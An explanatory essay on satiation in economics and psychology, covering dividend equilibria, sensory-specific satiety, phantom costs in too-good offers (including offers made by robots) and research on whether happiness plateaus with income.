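A payment of 2 coins to each person solves the problem. A now has an income of 8 and still buys four loaves. B has 4 and also buys four, so all eight loaves have a buyer. Economists call this outcome a dividend equilibrium because the payment distributes what satiated people leave unspent, much as a company distributes its profit. A does not spend her dividend, and the 2 coins B spends beyond the value of his own bread equal the value of the bread A gives up. The same dividend also eliminates the waste in the middle row, provided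 A buys only the four loaves she can use.

In *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, Allouch and Le Van (2008) add an imaginary good that explains where the dividend gets its value. They treat a satiated person as if she wanted more of this good, which can be pictured as tokens. If A and B each have one token worth two loaves, B sells his to A for two loaves and ends with four. A ends with four loaves and two tokens. The tokens give A a reason to part with her surplus loaves.

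### Who should get the dividends

Miyazaki and Takekuma (2010), in *On the equivalence between the rejective core and the dividend equilibrium*, trace the dividend equilibrium to the "coupons equilibrium" that Müller and Drèze (1980) introduced in *Optimality properties of rationing schemes* for economies with fixed prices. Under this form of rationing, shoppers need coupons as well as money. Lahiri (1993), in *Generalized Dreze-Muller Equilibrium*, treats coupons as a second currency that a planner can use to distribute goods more equally.

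Fixed prices create satiation even among people who always want more. Suppose the law sets the price of an egg at one loaf of bread. A woman with ten loaves might want to swap exactly four for eggs. She would still like more of both, but among the swaps the law permits, four is her satiation point. Dreze and Aumann (1986), in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*, therefore treated fixed-price markets as a special case of markets with satiation.

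They also found that every Pareto optimal allocation is a dividend equilibrium for some choice of dividends, so allowing any dividends does not narrow down which efficient allocation results. In the bread economy, a "dividend" of −6 for A and +6 for B takes away everything A owns and lets B buy all eight loaves. This is efficient because B wants every loaf, even though A gets nothing.

To narrow the choice, Dreze and Aumann used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that rewards each person according to what she adds, on average, to the groups she might join. They proved that in a market of many people, none of whom matters much individually, every allocation satisfying this rule comes from dividends that are never negative. The dividends depend on which trades a person could carry out, not on how much anyone wants, and someone with a wider range of possible trades receives at least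 as much as someone with a narrower one. This excludes the plan that takes away A's bread.

Economists also judge an allocation by whether some group would rather leave with its own goods. The core is the set of allocations that no group would leave. In very large markets of non-satiated people, the core contains exactly the competitive equilibria, which economists take as a reason to expect free bargaining to lead to market prices. This result fails with satiation. Add a third person, C, who like B owns two loaves and always wants more, and let A be indifferent to anything above four. If A, B and C receive 4, 3 and 3, then A and B can leave with their eight loaves and take four each, which helps B and leaves A no worse off. If B receives four and C two, A and C can do the same. Preventing this would take at least four loaves for each person, or twelve in all, and there are only ten. So if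 a group may leave whenever one member gains and none loses, the core is empty. If every member must gain, A has no reason to join a group once she has four loaves, and even the wasteful allocation in which she keeps six stays in the core.

Konovalov repaired the definition in *The core of an economy with satiation* (2005), and Miyazaki and Takekuma extended his result to markets with any mixture of consumers. In Braverman and colleagues' version, a person may join a breakaway group with either her original goods or the goods the allocation gave her. If she brings her original goods, she must strictly gain. Once A is satiated she cannot gain, so she can bring only the four loaves the allocation gave her, which leaves her nothing to offer B or C. The allocations that survive give A four loaves and divide the other six so that B and C each keep at least two. A planner can reach exactly these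 allocations by paying B and C dividends that total 2 coins, as long as A buys no more than she can use. How to divide the coins between B and C remains open.

### Where dividends fail

Satiation can also come from rules about what a person may hold. Braverman and colleagues study markets in which everyone can have at most one item, such as a place at a school, and nobody uses money. They begin with a 1979 example from Hylland and Zeckhauser, which we can picture as three colleagues sharing out one sunny room and two identical shady ones. Kim and Lee value the sunny room at 2 and a shady room at 1. Max values a shady room at 1 and the sunny one at 0. Each of the three owns a one-third chance of the sunny room and a two-thirds chance of a shady one.

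An efficient outcome gives Max a shady room for certain. Kim and Lee have the same income, so in equilibrium each must get an even chance of the sunny room or a shady one. Without dividends, no prices produce this outcome. If the sunny room costs more than a shady one, Kim and Lee cannot afford an even chance of it. If it costs less, Max cannot afford a shady room. If the prices are equal, Kim and Lee both demand the whole sunny room. At a price of 2 for the sunny room and 0 for a shady one, each person's share is worth ⅔. Max needs no money, while Kim and Lee each need 1. Splitting Max's ⅔ between them as a dividend gives each the missing ⅓.

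This remedy fails if the example changes slightly. Now there is one sunny room, one shady room and an attic. Kim and Lee each own half of the sunny room and half of the shady one, and Max owns the attic. Kim and Max value the sunny and shady rooms as before and put no value on the attic, but Lee likes the attic slightly more than the shady room. The sensible trade is for Lee to give Max his half of the shady room in return for half of the attic.

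For prices to support this trade, the sunny room would have to cost more than the shady one, or Kim and Lee would both want all of the sunny room. The shady room would have to cost more than the attic, or Max would want all of the shady room. But then Lee, who takes the attic where Kim takes the shady room, would have money left over and would spend it on more of the sunny room. Together, Lee and Kim would demand more of the sunny room than exists. Dividends would not help either, because nobody is fully satiated and so nobody leaves money unspent.

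Braverman and colleagues solve this with two currencies, say gold and silver, where any speck of gold is worth more than any amount of silver. The sunny room costs 1 gold, the shady room 1 silver, and the attic nothing. Kim and Lee each own goods worth half a gold and half a silver. Each spends the gold on half of the sunny room, and since they have some gold, the cheaper rooms are in effect free to them. Kim takes half of the shady room and Lee takes half of the attic. Lee has no use for his half silver, because it cannot buy any more of the sunny room. It goes to Max, who uses it to buy the remaining half of the shady room and keeps half of his attic.

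They call the result a lexicographic dividend equilibrium, since people compare prices in gold first and in silver only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. They prove that every market of this kind has such an equilibrium that is also efficient, provided there are enough currencies. In the proof, they first give everyone a tiny share of each item, so that an equilibrium with one currency exists, and then shrink the shares towards zero. In the attic example, the shady room's price shrinks towards zero along with the shares, while the sunny room's price stays at 1. The shady room's price would otherwise vanish, so they record it in the second currency.

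Allouch and Le Van object that any dividends require a planner, which is costly and hard to reconcile with the idea of a decentralised market. They show that, under technical conditions, an ordinary equilibrium exists even with satiated people if each of them would be equally content with some amount larger than she could ever get through trade. This explains the difference between the bread economies. An equilibrium exists if A is as content with ten loaves, or any other number above four, as she is with four, but not if she wants exactly four. In the equilibrium without dividends, however, she keeps two loaves she has no use for, so doing without a planner can mean accepting waste.

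### How much wanting the theorems need

Allouch and Le Van also question whether the usual assumption is realistic, remarking that "any moderately greedy person will testify to their occasional satiation". They add that satiation follows from the limited time people have to consume. The amounts they can consume are therefore limited too, and a continuous ranking of a limited set of options always has a best one. Theorists have responded by assuming only that satiation lies beyond anything people could reach through trade. In a village that bakes a hundred loaves a week, for example, a villager could be satiated at a thousand. This assumption is enough for an equilibrium to exist, and it is much weaker than assuming that nobody could ever have enough.

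The theorems don't require people to want ever more money either. In *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores*, Ray Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2026) model a labour market in which each worker stops when she reaches her earnings target. They prove that an equilibrium always exists and is Pareto optimal. A worker who has earned enough still wants less work, so she has a reason to avoid waste and meets her target with the least burdensome tasks she can find.

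The assumption matters more for judgements about distribution. Suppose A has six loaves and B has two. If A always wants more, taking a loaf from her harms her, so the allocation is efficient however hungry B is. If A wants only four, the allocation is wasteful, because she could give B two loaves and be no worse off. Assuming that everyone is non-satiated rules out surplus that its owner wouldn't miss, so an economist who assumes it cannot cite the efficiency of the market as evidence that no such surplus exists.

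Purchase records cannot show whether preferences are non-satiated either. Purchases that satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) are consistent with a non-satiated ranking, but they are also consistent with a constant utility function, which fits any set of purchases.

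## When more of a good stops being better, from the 1940s to 2026

Because purchase records show so little about satiation, some experimenters give things away. Hungry students who could eat as many sausages as they liked eventually stopped, and many strangers who were offered money to eat a cookie refused. But a person who refuses more is satiated in the economist's sense only if she has had enough. She may instead expect the extra to have some drawback, distrust whoever is offering it, or misjudge what it is worth.

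### Needs with a set point

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull published a theory of learning based on bodily needs. According to a University of Idaho lecture on his work, Hull held that when an animal responds to a stimulus and its need then falls, the stimulus becomes more likely to produce that response again. A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever learns to press it. If food rewards an animal only by reducing its hunger, food cannot reward an animal that isn't hungry.

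Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into equations. Each variable that the body regulates, such as its temperature or glucose level, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive is the distance between the body's present state and the set point, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. For a single variable at level h, with set point h* and a dose k, the simplest version is

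drive(h) = |h* − h|, and reward = drive(h) − drive(h + k).

Suppose the set point is 100 and the state is 80, so the drive is 20. A dose of 15 raises the state to 95 and cuts the drive to 5, for a reward of 15. A second dose of 15 takes the state to 110, which raises the drive from 5 to 10, so the reward is −5.

For several variables, the drive is (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m), where dᵢ is the distance of variable i from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin show that this formula fits animal behaviour better when n is greater than m and both are greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance. If the variable starts at 80 and its set point is 100, four successive doses of 5 bring rewards of 175, 125, 75 and 25, and a fifth brings −25. The rewards shrink with each dose, like the satisfactions in Menger's scheme.

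Unlike the wants in Menger's scheme, these needs affect one another. For an animal that is 20 units short of food, a meal that closes the gap is worth 400 if it has enough water, but only about 166 if it is also 20 units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin remark that people don't play chess on an empty stomach. Menger could explain that only by giving food higher numbers than chess.

An animal that maximises reward in this model doesn't want ever more of anything, but it does need to value later rewards less than immediate ones. If it valued them equally, the rewards along any route would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal at 80 could overshoot to 130, for a reward of −10, then return to 100, for a reward of 30, and its total of 20 would be the same as if it had gone straight to 100. If it counts a reward one step later at only 90 per cent, the detour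 is worth −10 + 0.9 × 30 = 17, so the direct route is better. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps it closest to its set points over time. Some AI researchers have since proposed similar objectives for artificial agents.

Hull's theory has trouble explaining why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories and reduces no need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate what a food will do for them from its taste and smell, and so overestimate saccharin. They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Some received the water in the mouth and others directly in the stomach, and only those that could taste it learned to peck. Yet when animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Taste made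 the water rewarding but the water itself ended the thirst, so an animal can keep wanting something that does nothing for its needs.

### Satiety for one food at a time

A person can have enough of one food and still be hungry for another. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes how the psychologist Edmund Rolls came across this while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. The neuron responded to a sweet taste until the monkey had eaten its fill. When Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, the neuron responded strongly again.

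Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, looked for the same pattern in 32 students. Each student tasted eight foods, rated them from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant), ate one of them for lunch until satisfied, and rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the rating of the food eaten had fallen by 0.97 on average, and the ratings of the other seven by 0.27. Most of this difference remained after twenty minutes. The students who ate roast beef liked it as much as before, but only four students ate each food, so this exception may mean little.

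In a second experiment, 24 students ate as much as they wanted of either sausages or cheese on crackers for lunch, then got a second course they didn't expect. Those given the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules of it on average, while those given the other food ate 2,937, more than twice as much. The more a student's liking for a food had dropped after the first course, the less of it he ate in the second.

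Other experiments have found that people eat more when a meal is varied. In one study described in *Sensory specific satiety*, people ate 60 per cent more in a four-course meal than in a single course. The same paper reports the effect in patients with amnesia, so it does not depend on remembering what one has just eaten. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies and found that greater variety raised intake by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The true size of the effect is uncertain because the results differed widely between studies, many of which had weaknesses that could have biased them. *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety* (Rolls and de Waal, 1985) reports evidence from an Ethiopian refugee camp that people can also tire of particular foods over a longer period.

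This is the satiation of single wants that Gossen and Menger described. It counts against strong monotonicity but not against local non-satiation, because a student who is full of sausages would still enjoy a little cheese.

### What free disposal can rescue

Economists usually reply to the student by invoking free disposal. The student can leave the extra sausages on his plate, sell them or give them to a friend, so a bigger helping cannot make him worse off. This reply depends on redefining his preferences to be about the amount he has available rather than the amount he eats.

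How much this helps depends on what he can do with the surplus. The table uses the earlier utility function, 10x − x², where x is the number of units consumed and utility is highest at five. It assumes that getting rid of a unit raises utility by the proceeds and lowers it by the cost.

| Units received | Must consume them all | Can throw units away at no cost | Each unit thrown away costs 3 | Each unit sold brings 2 |
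|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| 6 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 28 |
| 7 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 30 |
| 8 | 16 | 25 | 18 | 32 |

If he can throw units away for free, a sixth unit does him no harm, but it has no value to him either. Free disposal therefore supports the claim that more is never worse, but he is still satiated at five units. More is always better only if he can turn the surplus into something else he wants, such as money or a friend's gratitude. If getting rid of units is expensive, a large enough gift leaves him worse off than a small one.

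The assumption is reasonable for money in a bank account, or for spare loaves in a village with hungry neighbours. It fails for a piano delivered to a small flat, which takes up space until the owner pays someone to remove it. It also fails for things that use up time or attention. A person has to read part of an unwanted report before she knows it is worthless, and she cannot recover that time. It fails most plainly for food already eaten, because she cannot dispose of the second dose that took her past her set point.

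Throwing things away can also be unpleasant in itself. *When being wasteful appears better than feeling wasteful* (2010) discusses people who accept extra expense or effort to avoid feeling that they have wasted money. For them, disposal isn't free even when there is an empty bin outside the door.

### Larger sets that people price lower

In 1998 Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago asked people what they would pay for sets of dinnerware. Every piece in the smaller set was intact. The larger set had all the same pieces, plus more intact ones and several broken ones, so a buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have more than the smaller set contained. Yet people who saw only the larger set offered less than people who saw only the smaller one. Hsee called this the less-is-better effect. When people saw the two sets side by side, they offered more for the larger one.

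His explanation was that people judge an item by whatever is easy to evaluate. Few people know what a dinner set of a given size should cost, but anyone can see that some of it is broken. They may therefore price the set by the average quality of its pieces when they should add up what the pieces are worth. In an invented example, a set has six plates worth $5 each, or $30 in total. Adding two good cups worth $3 each and two broken ones worth nothing raises the total to $36 but lowers the average from $5 to $3.60.

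A buyer might also sensibly offer less for a set with broken cups because the damage could mean that someone had handled the whole set carelessly. But Hsee also found that people offered more for ice cream that overflowed a small cup than for a larger amount that did not fill a big one. Doubts about quality cannot explain that result, since a partly filled cup does not suggest that the ice cream is bad.

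The economist John List found the same reversal in a real market in 2002. At a trading-card show, he took bids on a set of good baseball cards and on a larger set that added a few poorer ones. Bidders who saw one set at a time bid less for the larger set, while those who saw both bid more for it. The bidders were spending their own money on goods they had come to buy, so the effect isn't limited to hypothetical questions.

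None of these people already had all the plates or cards they wanted. Comparing options side by side doesn't always lead to a wiser choice than judging each alone, but here the larger lot contains everything in the smaller one, and the buyer can discard the rest. The lower price for the larger lot is therefore an error of evaluation, unless the extra items give the buyer reason to think less of the others.

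### Gambles priced below their worst prize

In a study published in 2006, Uri Gneezy, List and George Wu asked some people to price a gift certificate and others to price a lottery that would pay either that certificate or a more valuable one. On average, people offered less for the lottery than for its worse prize. The researchers called this the uncertainty effect.

Dislike of risk cannot explain why people would pay less for the lottery than for the worse certificate. If the better certificate comes with probability p, the lottery's expected utility is u(worse) + p × [u(better) − u(worse)], which is never below u(worse). Even a pessimist who was sure of getting the worse certificate should pay as much for the lottery as for that certificate.

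Other researchers soon disputed the result. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen argued that many participants had misunderstood the lottery, and they found no effect among those who had understood it. Ondřej Rydval and colleagues used a physical lottery that was hard to misread, and their participants paid more for it than for its worse prize. But also in 2009, Uri Simonsohn still found the effect among people who had passed a comprehension test.

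In 2018, Robert Mislavsky and Simonsohn suggested instead that the participants were mostly reacting to a strange deal. The participants had been asked to pay for a coin flip that decided which gift certificate they received, and nobody had told them why the sale worked that way. When Mislavsky and Simonsohn added an unexplained feature that involved no risk, people lowered their offers just as much. Adding risk to an already odd transaction did not lower them further. If they are right, the effect is weak evidence about how people value uncertainty.

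### Offers that are too generous

In 2024, Andrew Vonasch of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and colleagues studied strange deals in ten experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. *Overly good deals put us off* (Young, 2024) describes the first, in which a man with a box of cookies approached strangers on a campus and offered some a cookie and others a cookie plus $2 for eating it. About 40 per cent took the plain cookie, but only 23 per cent took the cookie with the money. RNZ's *Too good to be true* reports that people who refused imagined that someone had poisoned the cookies or spat on them, or that they would owe the man a favour. Vonasch and his colleagues call such imagined drawbacks phantom costs.

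The other experiments used hypothetical offers. Participants became slightly more willing to take a job as the wage rose to about double the normal rate, and less willing when it became extremely high. Very cheap flights also put people off, but people became more interested when they learned that the seats were uncomfortable. Young explains that knowing about one drawback made them less likely to imagine a worse one, such as a poor safety record.

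In Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’*, Vonasch contrasts these results with the standard economic model, in which people always try to maximise gains. An economist could answer that the two cookies are different goods, because a cookie that a stranger pays you to eat is more likely to be bad. As with the excuses for cyclic preferences, this answer would be empty if it could explain any refusal. The flight experiment gives it some content, since people changed their minds when given a reason for the low price.

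Refusing the money can be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 strangers offering cookies has tampered with them. Of the tamperers, 1 in 10 would add money to get people to eat, while only 1 in 100 honest strangers would. Out of 10,000 strangers, 10 tamperers and 99 honest people would offer money, so about 9 per cent of the cookies that come with money would be bad. If a good cookie is worth $1 to a student and a bad one is as unpleasant as losing $50, a cookie offered without money is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = $0.49 to her. A cookie offered with $2 is worth about 2 + 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 50 = −$1.59. She should accept the cookie without money and refuse the one with $2, although she likes both cookies and money.

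The experiments did not measure how often such offers are traps, so they can't show whether real refusers were right. People aren't always so wary. Across the six studies in *There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, consumers were generally as likely to accept a "free" offer that required them to complete a survey or give personal information as one with no such requirement. People may be less deterred by a requirement the seller states openly than by one they have to imagine.

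### Suspicion of robots

A robot has no obvious selfish motive, so using one can help test whether suspicion depends on the giver's motives. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 people to imagine a human or a robot offering them a used car worth about $30,000 for either $29,900 or $5,000. The lower price made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the seller's manager, especially when the seller was human. Even so, the odds that they would buy were higher at $5,000 than at $29,900, by a factor of 2.8 with a human seller and 7.5 with a robot.

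Arithmetic shows why suspicion didn't stop them. At $29,900, a buyer who trusts the seller gains $100. At $5,000, she expects to gain more than that unless she thinks the car is at least 83 per cent likely to be worthless. This assumes that a worthless car costs her only its price, but the margin is wide enough to allow for some further loss.

By contrast, suspicion outweighed the benefit in a study where the benefit was much smaller. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, asked 664 people to imagine a human or one of five robots pointing out a free parking space in an unfamiliar area, with or without an offer of $10 for parking there. The money made people less likely to accept. Counting a refusal as 0 and an acceptance as 1, the researchers estimated that suspicion lowered acceptance by 0.28, while the offer's remaining effect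 raised it by 0.11, a net fall of 0.17. However, participants chose before they rated their suspicions, so some may have used the ratings to justify their choice.

The researchers had expected more human-like agents to arouse more suspicion. Participants who gave an agent a higher overall score for human-likeness were less suspicious of it, but this result is hard to interpret because the score included how warm and trustworthy the agent seemed. When the researchers compared the agents themselves, the human aroused the most suspicion, followed by an android that closely resembled him, and the four more mechanical robots aroused less. People were still warier of a robot that offered money than of one that didn't, so lacking an obvious selfish motive did not remove all suspicion.

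### Too many options

"More" can also mean more options. If a diner can ignore the dishes she doesn't want, a longer menu cannot make her worse off, which is free disposal applied to options. In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported a grocery shop experiment that seemed to contradict this. A large display of jams attracted more shoppers than a small one, but a much smaller share of those who stopped bought any jam, an effect psychologists call choice overload.

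Later experiments gave mixed results, with some showing overload and others showing that people did better with more options. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the available studies in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued that the mixed results followed a pattern. In their analysis, large assortments caused overload mainly when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, or people didn't know what they liked. The effect also depended on whether people meant to buy or only to browse.

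The effort of thinking could produce that pattern. In *Complexity Aversion*, Gu and Chan (2024) model an investor who subtracts a penalty for this effort from a plan's expected utility. One plan pays 1, 3 or 4, depending on which of three equally likely states the economy is in, and another always pays 2. The first plan pays 2.67 on average, but if she values money at face value, she will choose the second when the penalty for working through the first is more than 0.67. If she then learns from a report that the first plan will pay 3, she has nothing left to work through and chooses it.

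Gu and Chan measure complexity by the number of different outcomes a plan can have, and they don't model menus. But a shopper could make the same subtraction. Suppose the best jam on a small shelf is worth 10 to her and the best on a large shelf is worth 11, but the effort of finding it takes away 1 on the small shelf and 4 on the large one. The small shelf leaves her with 9 and the large one with 7. If she already knows which jam she wants, she has no search effort to subtract, and the large shelf is better. She could also avoid the problem by looking at only a few jams, so overload happens only if she finds it hard to ignore the rest.

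### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can often identify why people refuse more of a good by changing one feature of the offer and seeing whether they accept. A satiated person will keep refusing until she wants the good again, even if getting rid of the extra is free, the giver is honest and the comparison is clear.

| Case | Most likely cause | What should restore the appeal of more |
|---|---|---|
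| More sausages after a lunch of sausages, or a dose past the set point | Satiation | Waiting until the want returns |
| A piano in a small flat | Hidden cost | Free storage or removal |
| Choice overload, where it occurs | Hidden cost of thinking | Options that are easy to compare |
| A cookie with $2, or an extremely high wage | Inference about the offer | A believable reason for the generosity |
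| A lottery priced below its worst prize | Disputed: misunderstanding, or inference about an odd deal | A clear lottery with an ordinary explanation |
| Dinner sets with broken pieces, or card lots with poor cards | Error of evaluation | Seeing both lots together |

Saccharin fits the last cause too, although there the animal's error makes it want more of something useless.

These tests show why someone refused an offer, but not whether refusing was wise. Young points out that a false explanation may also persuade people to accept a suspiciously good deal. If a swindler's story persuades a customer to accept, then suspicion had been stopping her, and she would have been better off staying suspicious.

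## Money, happiness and stated wants, 1974 to 2026

A student who is full of sausages may still want cheese, and money can buy either. Money is therefore the hardest thing to have enough of, because a person is satiated with it only if she wants nothing more that it could buy, for herself or anyone else. Researchers have looked for this satiation point by asking people at different incomes how happy they are and, more recently, by asking people how much money they want. Neither answer shows whether they would turn money down, since people may want money that won't make them happier.

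### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin compared people's incomes with their answers to survey questions about happiness. Richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. In the modern version, which O'Connor (2026) gives in *The Easterlin Paradox*, happiness rises with income at any one time, both within and between countries, but over the long run it does not grow faster in countries whose economies grow faster.

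Easterlin (2001), in *Income and Happiness*, found a similar puzzle over the course of people's lives. In a 1994 American survey, 16 per cent of people with household incomes below $10,000 called themselves very happy, compared with 44 per cent of those with $75,000 or more. But average happiness stayed level in the groups he followed of Americans born in the same decade, even as their incomes rose towards retirement.

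Many writers have attributed to Easterlin the view that money stops mattering once people have met their basic needs. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, point out that he made the stronger claim that happiness does not rise as national income grows, however rich or poor the country is. Satiation could explain this result in rich countries but not in poor ones.

### What a logarithmic relation means

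When researchers compare people at one time, happiness usually rises with the logarithm of income, the same curve Bernoulli chose for the utility of wealth. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) estimates the slope from more than 1.5 million answers to the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). Other things equal, a person's score rises by about 0.4 points for each one-unit increase in ln(income). Since ln 2 is about 0.69, doubling any income adds about 0.28 points.

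| Annual income | Gain from doubling it | Gain from an extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.28 | 0.038 |
| $20,000 | 0.28 | 0.020 |
| $40,000 | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| $80,000 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| $1,280,000 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |

An extra $1,000 adds about 120 times as much happiness at an income of $10,000 as at $1.28 million. A graph of happiness against income in dollars therefore looks almost flat at high incomes, even though it never stops rising.

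The ladder stops at 10, so the curve cannot continue forever. But for someone with $10,000 a year and a score of 5.5, the world average, to reach the top, her income would have to double about 16 times, to roughly $770 million a year. The upper limit therefore does little to hold down the average score at ordinary incomes.

The shape of the curve also depends on treating every step of the ladder as equally large. If the step from 8 to 9 is a bigger improvement than the step from 4 to 5, the gains may shrink more slowly than the table suggests. But as with utility numbers, renumbering the steps cannot create or remove a satiation point in one person's scores.

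### Looking for a threshold between countries

By the early 2000s, several economists were arguing that happiness depends on national income only up to a threshold, which they put at between $8,000 and $25,000 per person. Richard Layard, for example, suggested $15,000 and later $20,000. Stevenson and Wolfers tested this by fitting two lines that met at a threshold, one for the countries below it and one for those above. The upper line would be flat if income stopped mattering above the threshold.

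They used Gallup data from 155 countries, which contain over 95 per cent of the world's people. Doubling a country's income per person was associated with a rise in its average ladder score of 0.17 standard deviations below $15,000 and 0.47 above it. Smaller surveys gave less certain results, and in three of ten comparisons from the World Values Survey they could not rule out a flat line among rich countries. They also found no flattening when they compared rich and poor people within countries, and concluded, "If there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it."

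But rich countries differ from poor ones in more than income. When Oparina and colleagues also controlled for social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption, the richer of the high-income countries were no longer significantly happier than the others. Perhaps money never mattered at that level and the richer countries had better institutions. Or perhaps money paid for the hospitals that lengthened people's lives, in which case controlling for life expectancy also removes part of the effect of money. Oparina and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the Gallup data which explanation is right.

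### The income plateau

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday feelings improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, while their overall judgements of their lives kept improving. One interpretation was that, beyond a comfortable income, extra money matters only when people stop to assess their lives.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, looked for the plateau using smartphones, which prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Their 1,725,994 reports showed no plateau. The slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

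The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans. Killingsworth replied that their incomes closely matched the national distribution, and that only a very particular bias could produce such a straight line. Income accounted for only a small part of the variation between people, less than 1 per cent for momentary feelings (a correlation of 0.09) and about 3 per cent for life satisfaction (0.17).

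Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from the survey questions. The 2010 survey asked for yes-or-no answers about feelings on the previous day, and someone who already answers yes cannot report feeling better. In the two studies that had found a plateau, over 70 per cent of answers from the poorest people were at the top of the scale for positive feelings. On his own scale, only 5.5 per cent of reports were at the top.

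He and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reported that the plateau exists only among the least happy 20 per cent. An invented example shows how both earlier results could be correct. Suppose there are five people at each of three incomes. Their happiness is scored from 0 to 100, and anyone at 50 or above would answer yes when asked if she was happy yesterday.

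| Income | Happiness of the five people, from lowest to highest | Average | Would answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 30, 45, 60, 70, 80 | 57 | 60% |
| $100,000 | 40, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 64 | 80% |
| $200,000 | 40, 62, 73, 85, 95 | 71 | 80% |

The average rises by 7 with each doubling of income, as in Killingsworth's study. The share of people answering yes stops rising at $100,000, as in Kahneman and Deaton's, because the least happy person scores 40 at both $100,000 and $200,000. The others are happier at $200,000, but they already answer yes at $100,000. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, conclude that the 2010 questions detected the absence of misery better than the presence of happiness. The joint reanalysis also found that happiness rises faster at high incomes among the happiest people. This offsets the flattening among the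 least happy, so the average follows a straight line.

Killingsworth told Fortune (2025) that more money won't help someone who is "rich and miserable". Rohrer and Wenz (2024) argue in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* that the data do not support such a conclusion. The least happy person at $100,000 and the least happy person at $200,000 are different people. Suppose the first hates a job she cannot afford to leave, and the second has an illness that money cannot cure. Doubling the first person's income might raise her happiness from 40 to 62, even though the lowest score is 40 at both incomes. Rohrer and Wenz add that the reanalysis by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers did not adjust for other factors that could affect both income and happiness, such as health.

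Studies of lottery winners and twins provide better evidence that money itself makes a difference, because winning is a matter of luck and identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing. Oparina and colleagues report that estimates from Swedish lottery winners and Chinese twins are close to their estimate from comparing richer and poorer people around the world. In that comparison, which does not adjust for other differences, people with twice the income score about 0.4 points higher on the ladder on average.

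### Happiness among the very rich

Few surveys include many people with incomes above a few hundred thousand dollars, so they could miss a plateau that begins above that level. In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared 33,269 working Americans with two groups of wealthy people from earlier studies, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group came from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans and the other was made up of millionaires from around the world. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, Americans with low incomes averaged just above 4, while the wealthiest groups averaged close to 6. The wealthy were also significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year.

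The difference in happiness between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the difference between middle-income and low-income people. The upper gap is larger because the wealthy are so much richer, even though each extra dollar adds far less happiness. A logarithmic curve, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, can produce this pattern. Going from $20,000 to $80,000 a year takes two doublings. Three times that gain in happiness takes six more, which brings income to about $5 million a year.

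The comparison is rough, because the groups came from different studies and the millionaires from different countries. It also doesn't show that wealth caused the difference. Killingsworth thinks money alone is unlikely to make most people that much happier.

### Growth and happiness over time

All these comparisons are between people or countries at one time, so they do not settle Easterlin's claim about growth. O'Connor argues that many attempts to refute that claim mistake short-run swings for long-run trends. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers with the economy, so a survey series that begins in a slump will show income and happiness rising together, even if happiness only returns to its earlier level. He recommends using periods of at least ten years, and preferably a whole cycle of boom and recession.

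Some of his examples are hard to explain if money matters most to the poor. Nigeria's income per person was under $1,000 in 1990 and more than quintupled by 2012, but average life satisfaction fell. India's economy also grew quickly, and its happiness stagnated. In a 2022 study of up to 123 countries, Easterlin and O'Connor found a weaker relation between growth and happiness in poorer countries than in developed ones, and they could not reliably distinguish it from zero in either group.

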